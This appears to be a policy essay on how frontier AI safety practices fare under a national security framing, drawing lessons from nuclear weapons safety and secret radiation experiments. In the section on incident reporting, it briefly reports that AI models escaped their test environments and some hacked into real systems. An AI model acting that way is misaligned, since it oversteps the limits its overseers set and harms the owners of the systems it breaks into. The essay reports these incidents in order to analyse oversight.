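# Which AI Safety Practices Survive When AI Development Becomes a National Security Matter

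## The safety practices at stake and what a national security framing changes

AI safety practices are routines for preventing harm from AI models. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, train it to refuse certain requests, guard it against theft and publish some of what they learn. Private companies with products to sell developed many of these routines for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

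Governments have since begun to treat the same models as a national security matter. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025; opening reproduced online by Chiang), the White House called an "unquestioned and unchallenged" American lead a "national security imperative". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "AI". Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

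A national security framing could help or harm safety. Classification could stop developers from publishing test results, but an intelligence agency may guard a model better than a young company can. The effect probably differs by practice, so each should be assessed separately.

### Nine practices

Most large developers describe their safety practices in a frontier safety policy, a document on how the company will handle severe risks. METR, a non-profit that tests models and first proposed such policies in 2023, compared those of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The typical policy names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The company then tests how close its model is to that threshold, and tightens its protections or stops if it is too close.

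Many of the other practices therefore depend on testing before release, or pre-deployment evaluation. Nine of the twelve policies specify when or how often to test. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities, and a test that fails to do so can make a dangerous model seem less capable than it is.

Usage policies and refusals both limit what people can do with a model after release. A usage policy sets written limits on what customers may do. Anthropic has quarrelled with the Pentagon over such limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A refusal is a model's trained tendency to turn down certain requests, whatever the contract allows. Developers back refusals up with classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. In November 2026 Anthropic held back new models because its classifiers were not yet good enough, as Johnson reported in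 *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Even in commercial use, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety policy, lets trusted users get exemptions from the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons work.

Outside evaluation means testing by people outside both the developer and the government that buys or uses the model. Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access", according to Johnson. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a one-page White House accord in September 2026 that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu describes it as industry self-regulation.

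When a company publishes its risk findings, people without such access can check its reasoning. Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its tests, its protections and its judgement of whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Incident reporting covers what goes wrong afterwards. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped their test environments, and some hacked into real systems. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to legislate on reporting such incidents. Governments have started to do some of this among themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed White House steps towards an incident hotline with China.

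Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include protections for them. In 2024, Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access to the weights, make that access expire, and plant fake weights as bait for intruders, according to its policy history page (Anthropic, 2026).

A developer that is free to withhold or pause a model can act on a bad test result. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so in the spring of 2026, when it kept its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns. Staff freedom to raise concerns helps when managers would rather not hear the result. OpenAI executives, for example, brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York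 Times investigation that Basu cites. Anthropic's policy allows anonymous reports, protects those who make them from retaliation, and rules out non-disparagement terms that would stop employees from voicing safety concerns in public.

### Securitisation

Political scientists call the shift in how governments see these models "securitisation". Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies it to American debates about AI. In securitisation, an actor claims that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, insists that the matter is urgent, and shows a willingness to set ordinary rules aside. The theory calls the thing that needs protecting, usually the nation, the "referent object". An audience then accepts or rejects the exceptional measures, and the claim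 is only an attempt at securitisation unless an audience accepts it.

Calling an issue securitised means that people have been persuaded it is a mortal danger, whether or not it is one. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, accepts that frontier AI deserves security attention in some respects. One of its examples is a Chinese state-sponsored group that, according to Anthropic, used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. RUSI objects to the procedure, in which a few people decide who may use the models on terms that nobody else can see.

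Officials can also talk about security without asking for exceptional powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish a logic of threat from a logic of risk. The logic of threat starts from an adversary and justifies secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival, while the logic of risk starts from conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precaution, monitoring and safety margins. The nine practices belong to the logic of risk.

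Two researchers coded 25 texts from American agencies, technical organisations and news media. The label "adversary" appeared together with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once, while "risk" appeared with "regulation" 66 times. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly treated AI as a risk to manage, although it also invoked national security. The sample is small and selected, and it shows how institutions talk, which may differ from what they do. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that safety practices suffer whenever a government mentions security. More depends on whether the government focuses on managing risk or countering an adversary, and on what powers it has over the developer.

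### What changes when the state steps in

A state can be a sponsor that pays for a model's development, a customer that buys access to the model, a gatekeeper that decides who may release or use it, or all three at once. The state's involvement may change four things.

One change is who bears the risk. A company whose model does harm can lose customers, lawsuits and investors, so it bears some of the losses, though far from all. Basu reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but most of the people facing those risks will not be shareholders. A state can relieve the developer of even its part of the losses, by promising to cover them or by treating them as necessary for defence. Officials then decide how much danger is acceptable, and the people exposed to it may be soldiers, or people abroad who have no say in the decision.

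A national security framing also changes who may know why the government reviews a model. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, provides for a government preview of certain models before release and uses a classified threshold to select them. An American developer may know why officials want to see its model, but its customers, its critics and most outside evaluators do not. RUSI points to a different approach in the European Union, where the AI Office can demand information and run its own evaluations under powers published in the AI Act.

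A national security framing also changes who can say no. In a commercial setting, the developer can refuse a customer or hold a model back, and usually the worst that follows is lost business. A government acting as gatekeeper can forbid a release the developer wants, and as a powerful customer it can penalize the developer for refusing a use. The preview under the executive order is voluntary, but RUSI observes that a government can also order companies to provide what they now offer, and that a firm the same government has just labeled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to decline. Employees and outside evaluators have even less power, since their objections usually work by reaching the public.

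Finally, a national security framing changes what counts as failure. A safety team is trying to prevent harm caused by the model, while a government that wants an unchallenged lead also counts it as failure if a rival gets ahead. By that measure, every month of testing adds a security risk. A developer can hold both views. Amodei argues for slowing down at this stage and also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But if a test result calls for a long delay, someone has to decide which aim takes priority.

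### Four outcomes

When the state becomes involved in AI development, a safety practice may be dropped, kept or added. It is dropped if people stop doing it, or if they still do it but can no longer act on the result. It is kept if it continues much as before and outsiders can still see as much of it. It is added if the security framing introduces a safeguard that was missing. Governments do have things to add. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in weapons and cyber defence, and secure computing as government assets that no company can replicate. The list is hard to dispute, though OpenAI has its own reasons to want a federal framework.

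The fourth fate is that a practice moves out of public view, meaning it continues but outsiders can no longer see its rules or its results. This is easy to mistake for the first fate, because outsiders can't distinguish a test that nobody runs from one whose results nobody may publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies met officials at the White House in August 2026 to clarify how the government would handle frontier models, and that the government kept the resulting rulebook private.

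Anthropic's policy contains a usable test for how much secrecy is too much. The company may redact parts of a Risk Report for reasons that include "national security restrictions" and trade secrets. It counts a report as "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The same standard works for a government's test results. A reader can still judge the conclusions without the recipe for a pathogen, but perhaps not without a threshold.

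A practice can also meet more than one of these fates at once, or different fates in different settings. A government may add a new test and keep its criteria secret from the start. A company may keep refusals in the model it sells to the public and remove them from a military customer's version.

### Security pressure and commercial pressure

It is easier to see that a practice has weakened than to know why. Companies also cut safeguards under commercial pressure, and Amodei calls the race to the bottom between them "very real". If a developer shortens its tests in the same year it signs a defence contract, the two may be unrelated.

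Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy illustrate the problem. GovAI, a research centre, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

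The stated reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful one stops while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but says it wants to prepare for it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

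The new text keeps some duties to delay, but they now depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its rivals at that level can make such a case and it cannot. Neither duty applies in a close race where some rivals are careless, which is the likelier situation. The revision also added safeguards, including the Risk Reports and a rule that the board and the company's oversight trust must both approve a report that relies heavily on the argument that others are no safer.

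People disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, had already argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Both can be right, because a company can reserve the right to withdraw a promise and still disappoint people who relied on it.

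Anthropic's explanation of its February revision does not cite government pressure, although the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on use in the same year. It presents governments as a possible remedy, through rules that would bind every developer. This account is not conclusive, since a company that needs official goodwill has little reason to disclose official pressure. But it fits the content of the revision, in which the new duties to delay depend on what competitors do, as one would expect if competitors were the concern.

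Other cases need firmer evidence than motive. The best evidence is an order, contract term or classification rule that names the practice. A difference between customers also helps. If a developer drops a safeguard for one agency but keeps it for everyone else, a general race for market share is a poor explanation. Even then, security and commercial pressures can merge, because companies compete for lucrative government contracts. When a security demand reaches a developer as a commercial opportunity, it is more useful to ask who wrote the contract term.

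Competition does not always push towards haste, either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent at the opening. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is thin evidence that investors reward caution. The delay is more informative, because it came nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. The February revision removed a self-imposed duty, but Anthropic said in April that it remained free to pause. A government that can order a release or punish a refusal threatens that freedom.

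## The nuclear weapons programme: safety inside a secret project

The US government funded its nuclear weapons programme, bought what it produced and controlled access to it. The Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over in 1947. Universities and companies ran the laboratories and factories under contract, but the government was their only buyer and they had little fear of losing it to a rival. Competition for customers is therefore a poor explanation for any lapses in safety. People who call for an "AI Manhattan Project" also take this programme as their model.

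### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Early in the project the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei react with one another and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air faster than the heat escaped, the reaction would spread. Some of the project's leaders took the idea seriously enough to consider stopping. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior scientists, as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

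Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in a 1991 interview that Teller put Emil Konopinski, "a very good calculator", on the problem. Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller wrote up the result in a classified report, LA-602. They compared how fast nitrogen reactions would produce energy with how fast hot electrons would radiate it away. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed the worst case, in which every high-energy collision produced a reaction. They found that even then the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

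The safety margin narrowed as the temperature rose, with the ratio of energy losses to gains falling to about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees. But a bomb would need a volume of more than a thousand cubic metres to heat enough air to that temperature, and at that size a further kind of energy loss would stop the reaction. The three physicists still called more work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

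LA-602 was careful safety work. It used pessimistic assumptions, stated the safety margin and recorded the remaining doubts, and its conclusion was right. But only people with a clearance could check the argument, and Teller, who had raised the alarm, helped to write the report. It also dates from 1946, the year after the first test. Bethe remembered the question as settled. Nobody outside the project knew that the physicists had considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, although everyone would have been killed if it had.

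### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Los Alamos was slower to protect its own staff. A piece of plutonium becomes critical when each nucleus that splits causes, on average, at least one more to split. Surrounding the plutonium with material that reflects neutrons back into it brings it closer to that point. The laboratory needed to know exactly how close, so its scientists moved the reflectors by hand and measured the effect.

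On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium sphere when the assembly went critical. Only a security guard was with him. Daghlian died 26 days later, according to the Linda Hall Library. The laboratory then banned solo work on hazardous experiments, but staff kept assembling cores by hand because the work was urgent, as Paxton recounts in *Thirty-Five Years at Pajarito Canyon Site* (1981).

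Nine months later, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold two beryllium shells apart around the same plutonium core when his hand slipped. The National Park Service's *Slotin Building* describes a wave of heat and a blue glow in the air. Slotin died nine days later. Nobody had planned the experiment. A colleague who was about to take over the work had asked for a demonstration, and Slotin offered to do one "in about two minutes".

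Raemer Schreiber, who was in the room, recorded that detail in a memo a week later. *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints the memo. Schreiber thought a new set of rules would not prevent more accidents, because Slotin had nominally complied with the existing ones. He wanted several people to see each plan in advance, any one of whom could veto it, and observers whose job was to stop anything that looked dangerous. He thought anyone who stopped being nervous about the work should move to another job. He wrote that nearly everyone in the room should share any blame equally, since they knew enough to object and had said nothing.

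The deputy director suspended hand assembly after Slotin's accident. By April 1947 staff were running the experiments from a control room a quarter of a mile away. Besides two accidents with an assembly called Lady Godiva, Paxton counts six later occasions when a runaway reaction started unintentionally and distance protected the operators.

Malenfant judges the management of 1945 and 1946 "negligent", partly because two smaller accidents in the summer of 1945 had already shown the danger. The laboratory ended hand assembly only after two deaths, but it then had a remote-controlled replacement running within a year. The people who could order the change had worked alongside the victims. Remote control also helped the mission, because it let scientists produce bursts of radiation too intense for anyone to survive at close range. Safety changes took much longer when they required the armed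 services to give up something they wanted.

### Goldsboro and the one-in-a-million rules

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The Air Force was then keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock in case of a Soviet attack. Both bombs were in the "safe" position, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014). But the breakup released one of them much as a crew would have deliberately. Its parachute opened and its trigger mechanisms engaged.

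Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, reviewed the accident in 1969. The bomb had four safety mechanisms. One did not work in the air, and the break-up defeated two more (The Commercial Dispatch, *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961*, 2013). That left a single low-voltage switch. Jones concluded that this model of bomb had never been safe enough for airborne alert. Airborne alert flights had ended the year before, after two more crashes, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Jones's assessment became public in 2013, when the writer Eric Schlosser obtained it through a freedom of information request (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961*, 2013).

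By then designers had worked for decades under numerical rules. Earlier requirements often limited the chance of an accidental explosion to one in a million, without specifying whether that applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. If the limit applied to each weapon each year, an arsenal of 30,000 weapons could have about a 3 per cent chance of an accidental explosion each year.

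In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, set more exact limits. The Walske criteria apply before a warhead receives the signal that prepares it to arm. In normal storage and operation, the chance that faulty components set off a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's life. In an accident such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed one in a million per warhead. A panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell reprinted the criteria for Congress in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990).

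A nuclear weapon is one-point safe if setting off its conventional explosive at a single point has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. A bullet or a crash would more likely set off the explosive this way than produce the even squeeze on the plutonium needed for a full nuclear explosion. The design itself has to meet this limit, without relying on a removable safety device.

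To meet the accident limit, Sandia's engineers sealed the parts that detonate the warhead behind a barrier with two electrical gates, called strong links. One lets current through only when an operator enters a specific code, the other only when the weapon senses the motion of its proper flight. Tests suggested that a strong link would fail less than once in a thousand accidents. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. A "weak link", a part the warhead needs to detonate, is built to break in a fire before the strong links fail.

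The arithmetic is valid only if the links are independent and engineers have thought of the right accidents. The House Armed Services Committee panel said that nobody could confirm such odds for every contingency. In the late 1980s, faster computers let the weapons laboratories model explosions in three dimensions instead of two. Insiders found that some of the older results were misleading and that some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than anyone had believed. The panel wanted to preserve the two rival design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, so that each could check the other's work, which was the closest thing to outside review in a secret programme.

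Permissive action links, or coded locks, guard against a different danger, the unauthorized use of a weapon by someone who has it. The lock keeps the weapon from arming until the user enters the right code. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, dates their introduction to the early 1960s, when the United States was placing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. Drell's panel was satisfied with the controls on Air Force bombs and missiles. It was less sure about the Navy's missile submarines, whose crews were required to have an outside order before launching but could physically launch without an outside code.

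### Why known fixes waited

Writing the rules was easier than applying them to weapons already in service. An earlier government task group had found it "distressing" that work to modify the weapons began only in 1984, when technical ways to make the stockpile safer had been identified in 1973. By 1990, 52 per cent of the stockpile had the strong-link system and 25 per cent had an insensitive explosive, which is far less likely to go off in a crash. Until the rest were retired or modified, they did not meet criteria in force since 1968.

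The worst case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert at their bases. A fire on the aircraft might scatter the warhead's plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Stevens records that Sandia questioned the safety of air-delivered weapons on alert in 1974. Sixteen years of internal warnings did not get the missiles removed from the alert bombers, and they came off in June 1990, after the concern became public. Publicity may not have been the only cause, since the Cold War was ending in the same months and taking the missiles off alert was a smaller military sacrifice than it would have been in 1980.

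The public part of the House Armed Services Committee report describes who had reason to block the fixes, though it names nobody who did. Modernization programmes put yield, payload and range first, and improvements to old weapons competed for money with the production of new ones. The service that would use a weapon chaired the main committees that reviewed its safety, and most of their members reported to that service. A one-star admiral at the Energy Department chaired another safety committee, some of whose members outranked him. The panel called this a "career threatening" conflict of interest. The official in the department's top weapons post was supposed to balance the military's demands, but the post had been vacant or filled by an acting official for more than three years.

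Officials rejected safer materials for the Trident II missile even though the loss in performance would have been small. Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so a warhead that uses it is heavier. When officials settled the design in 1983, they could have used it by putting seven warheads on each missile instead of eight, or by giving up perhaps 10 per cent of the range. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 per cent. Officials kept the range and the eight warheads because they thought submarine bases were isolated enough that the added safety mattered little.

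That judgement had some basis. No American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and none had scattered plutonium in an accident since 1968. Drell's panel praised that record but attributed it partly to luck. It wanted designers to have to show that a weapon was safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous. It also proposed "red teams" to attack each design, with direct access to the secretaries of defence and energy.

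### The people outside the fence

Walske's limits covered only nuclear explosions. In 1990 there was still no numerical limit for accidents that scattered plutonium, although a weapon was more likely to hurt people nearby that way. The House Armed Services Committee panel estimated that if the conventional explosive in one warhead went off, it could contaminate about a hundred square kilometres downwind. Cleanup might cost more than half a billion dollars. Weapons travelled about a million miles a year between factories and bases. The Energy Department flew only warheads with insensitive explosive, but the Pentagon had no such rule.

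Officials at the factories sometimes deliberately exposed people living nearby to radiation. Hanford, in Washington state, extracted plutonium by dissolving uranium fuel from its reactors. Fuel that has just left a reactor contains iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Hanford's operators normally let fuel cool for about three months, which left less than a two-thousandth of the iodine. In December 1949 they dissolved fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, when a quarter of the iodine remained, and bypassed the equipment that usually cleaned the exhaust. About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 drifted over the surrounding towns and farms.

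This was the Green Run, named after the "green", or uncooled, fuel. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from their emissions, so Hanford switched off a working safeguard for a night to produce the pollution the exercise needed. Residents found out in 1986, when the Energy Department released thousands of pages of old Hanford documents under public pressure. Unlike the hospital patients and soldiers in the radiation experiments, the people exposed were not test subjects but happened to be downwind.

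Routine production did damage too. Hanford left tens of millions of gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have leaked. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium cores for warheads, to investigate environmental crimes, and the contractor later pleaded guilty. Managers had neglected the site for the sake of output, and its shutdown interrupted production of the Trident II warhead.

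### Who checks the programme

The Atomic Energy Commission made the weapons and judged whether its own plants were safe. In 1954 Congress created a similar conflict of interest by making it responsible for both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. Critics argued that the commission was too lenient with an industry it was trying to build. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave civilian regulation to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Weapons work went to a separate agency and then, in 1977, to the new Energy Department, and each still oversaw the safety of its own weapons production.

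Congress did not create the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board until 1988, when the state of the weapons plants was becoming a scandal. The board's members and staff are independent of the Energy Department, have access to classified information, and can publish recommendations that the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject, but they cannot order a plant to close. The law also excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's remit, though its staff may see information about them when reviewing a plant. Scrutiny of the warheads from outside the two departments still depends on Congress commissioning someone like Drell.

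The old double role has recently returned for some civilian reactors. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, and the Energy Department took on a programme to get at least three experimental commercial reactors running by 4 July 2026. The department was to oversee the companies' safety while also trying to meet the deadline. NPR reported in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) that during the autumn and winter the department rewrote its internal safety orders and shared them with the companies but not the public. The new orders cut 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total, and loosened requirements for security and for protecting groundwater.

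In *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, a statement for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lyman (2026) objected that vague standards had replaced detailed requirements and left much to the companies' discretion. The department said it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety, but the copies NPR saw had "Approved" on the cover and were not marked as drafts. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* reports that the department published the rules about a month after the first story, and that its Idaho laboratory told NPR this in reply to a freedom of information request. The orders cover reactors, not warheads, and cutting pages does not prove that a reactor is less safe, but ten companies could read the rules while people who might live near the reactors did not know the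 rules existed.

The programme's safety practices fall under all four outcomes. It added the most where insiders understood the danger and were exposed to it themselves: remote handling, numerical limits and coded locks. Testing continued throughout, but test results and incident reports were no longer made public, and the Green Run stayed secret for 37 years. Sandia staff could still raise concerns about the weapons on alert, and in 1984 the government began to modify the stockpile. But the SRAM-A stayed on alert until 1990, 16 years after Sandia's warning, so the programme let staff raise concerns but did not give their warnings much force. Outside evaluation of the weapons plants began four decades late, and outside evaluation has never been a permanent part of weapons design.

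## Secret experiments on people: a protection that was itself classified

Besides the Green Run, federal agencies sponsored several thousand experiments between 1944 and 1974 that measured what radiation did to individual people, often without their knowledge. The agencies sponsored most of these experiments openly. In 1993 the Albuquerque Tribune reported that Manhattan Project doctors had secretly injected hospital patients with plutonium, and President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate. The committee's *ACHRE Report* (1995) found that senior officials had discussed rules for such experiments from the first years of the Cold War. Some of the rules were strict for their time, but officials classified or barely circulated them.

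### The plutonium injections

Workers building the bomb were handling plutonium, and the project's doctors needed to know how the body absorbs and excretes it. From 1945 to 1947 they injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, six with uranium and five with polonium. Nobody expected the injections to benefit the patients, who were at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, and at hospitals affiliated with the universities of Rochester, California and Chicago.

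Doctors at different hospitals told patients different things, according to the Advisory Committee's reconstruction fifty years later. At Oak Ridge, a doctor who claimed to have injected Mr Cade, an apparently healthy man in his early fifties, reported that nobody had obtained Cade's consent. A Chicago investigator recalled in 1974 telling patients that the substance "was not necessarily for the benefit of the patients". The committee thought this misleading because it implied some chance of benefit. According to a second-hand account, doctors in California told patients that the new substance resembled others used to control growth. All the evidence suggests that the plutonium and uranium patients at Rochester knew nothing. The five polonium patients there reportedly volunteered after hearing about "the general problem", so it was possible to ask patients for consent.

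The doctors did try to limit the danger. Plutonium might cause cancer after ten or twenty years, so they often chose patients who seemed likely to die sooner, and at Chicago they gave the highest doses only to the terminally ill. But some diagnoses were wrong, and a few of the Rochester patients were still alive more than twenty years later. The committee could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone.

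### "Adverse effect on public opinion"

When the Atomic Energy Commission replaced the Manhattan Project, it inherited a recommendation to declassify a report on two of the Chicago patients. A declassification officer refused. *The AEC's Reaction*, a section of the Advisory Committee's report, recounts that the officer thought it unlikely that the doctors had acted without consent but could find no statement that they had obtained it. Without such a statement, the experimenters and the government were open to "a devastating lawsuit".

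On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the commission issued a general instruction based on that worry. His memorandum, quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), barred the release of any document that referred to human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Staff were to classify such papers "secret". In July the heads of the biology and health divisions at Argonne, a commission laboratory, argued that releasing the plutonium reports would not harm the national interest. The commission still refused, because the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment.

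In a letter the same month as Haywood's memorandum, the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set out its first conditions for experiments on patients. The research had to offer some hope of helping the patient, and two doctors had to certify that the patient understood and was willing. In a November letter, he asked for "informed consent in writing". Seventeen of the 18 plutonium injections came before these letters, and none of the 17 met the conditions. When officials then reviewed old papers, they could declassify a secret experiment only if it had met the conditions, so the experiments that had wronged patients had to stay secret.

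The new rule also did little for later patients. Elmer Allen, injected in California in July 1947, was the only plutonium patient it could have covered. Two doctors attested that he had consented. The committee accepted that they might have told him the procedure was experimental, but thought it unlikely that they had told him it would not help him. Between 1953 and 1957, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital and the commission's Oak Ridge laboratory injected uranium into 11 patients with terminal conditions. One had arrived unconscious after an accident and was never identified, so he could not have consented, and presumably no relative consented for him. His autopsy found kidney damage from the uranium. One of the investigators testified in 1995 that he used to give patients all the information he had.

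The Advisory Committee's notes on secrecy show that the commission's review became routine. In 1948 the insurance branch considered whether one report might "arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, and public relations and insurance staff were still vetting medical papers in April 1949. In 1951 President Truman limited classification to national security matters, but officials could still ask researchers to keep unclassified work from the press. The full report on the plutonium injections became the basis for safety procedures at plutonium plants, yet the public could not get it until 1971. Two years later, commission officials examined surviving patients without telling two of them why.

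### The Wilson memorandum

The Pentagon adopted a stricter rule and hid it more thoroughly. In August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted German doctors of murder and torture in the name of medical research, and set out ten rules for experiments on people. The rules are now called the Nuremberg Code, and the first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". By 1952 American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was making progress in chemical and biological weapons, and they wanted human volunteers for research on defences. A Pentagon lawyer, Stephen Jackson, recommended adopting the code.

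Charles Wilson, the new defence secretary (not the Wilson who was the commission's general manager), did so on 26 February 1953. The Department of Defense's *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953), known as the Wilson memorandum, reproduces most of the code almost word for word. Wilson also required subjects to sign a consent form in front of a witness, banned experiments on prisoners of war, and required the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force to approve each experiment in writing. He removed the code's possible exception for potentially deadly experiments in which the doctors were also subjects.

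Wilson also classified the document Top Secret. According to the Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records* (1997), this was normal for memoranda on weapons of mass destruction. The classification made little sense for this one, since most of the text came from a court judgement. Wilson addressed it to the three service secretaries and sent copies to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Research and Development Board, which coordinated military science. The next day the board's head of administration asked to copy it for five committees that dealt directly with human experiments, but Wilson's office refused.

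Each service then decided how widely to share the rule. In the Army, it had reached at least one chemical warfare researcher by May 1953, and the Army secretary asked officials to consider lowering the classification so that more people could see it. But in 1954 the Army's surgeon general described the policy as a "non-mandatory guide" for contract research, which left university and hospital researchers without a clear duty to follow it. The Pentagon's search found no evidence that the Navy secretary passed the memorandum down, although the Navy had required since 1951 that subjects be volunteers. In the Air Force, the memorandum reached six senior offices within two weeks, but there is no record of it going further. Air Force research regulations did not require informed consent until 1965.

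The Pentagon declassified the memorandum on 22 August 1975, more than 22 years after Wilson signed it. By then the health department had published its own consent rules, which applied to the research it funded and later became the model for other agencies. Also in 1975, an Army inspector general reported that the Army had applied Wilson's policy inconsistently in its drug experiments. Because the policy had been classified, soldiers in those experiments could hardly have complained that the Army breached it.

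### Patients instead of volunteers

Wilson's policy covered research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. In 1962 a formal Army regulation extended the policy to other research, but it excluded clinical studies until 1973. This left a gap for military research on sick people, and the services had already begun to use that gap.

In 1949 medical advisers to a nuclear-powered aircraft project recommended irradiating human volunteers, because the Air Force wanted to know how much radiation a crew could take and still fly. The Atomic Energy Commission's medical division objected. In November 1950 Army general James Cooney proposed exposing 200 military volunteers to doses he presumed were safe. The division's advisory board answered that animal experiments and existing clinical data would be enough.

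The Air Force then turned to cancer patients. In its plan for a study at the MD Anderson Hospital in Houston, it noted that "top military authority" had forbidden direct experiments and that hospital patients were the only remaining source of human data. From 1951 it paid for tests of patients' coordination and mental performance, but not for the radiation. This let the military collect data without breaking the ban, because the patients' doctors were irradiating them anyway.

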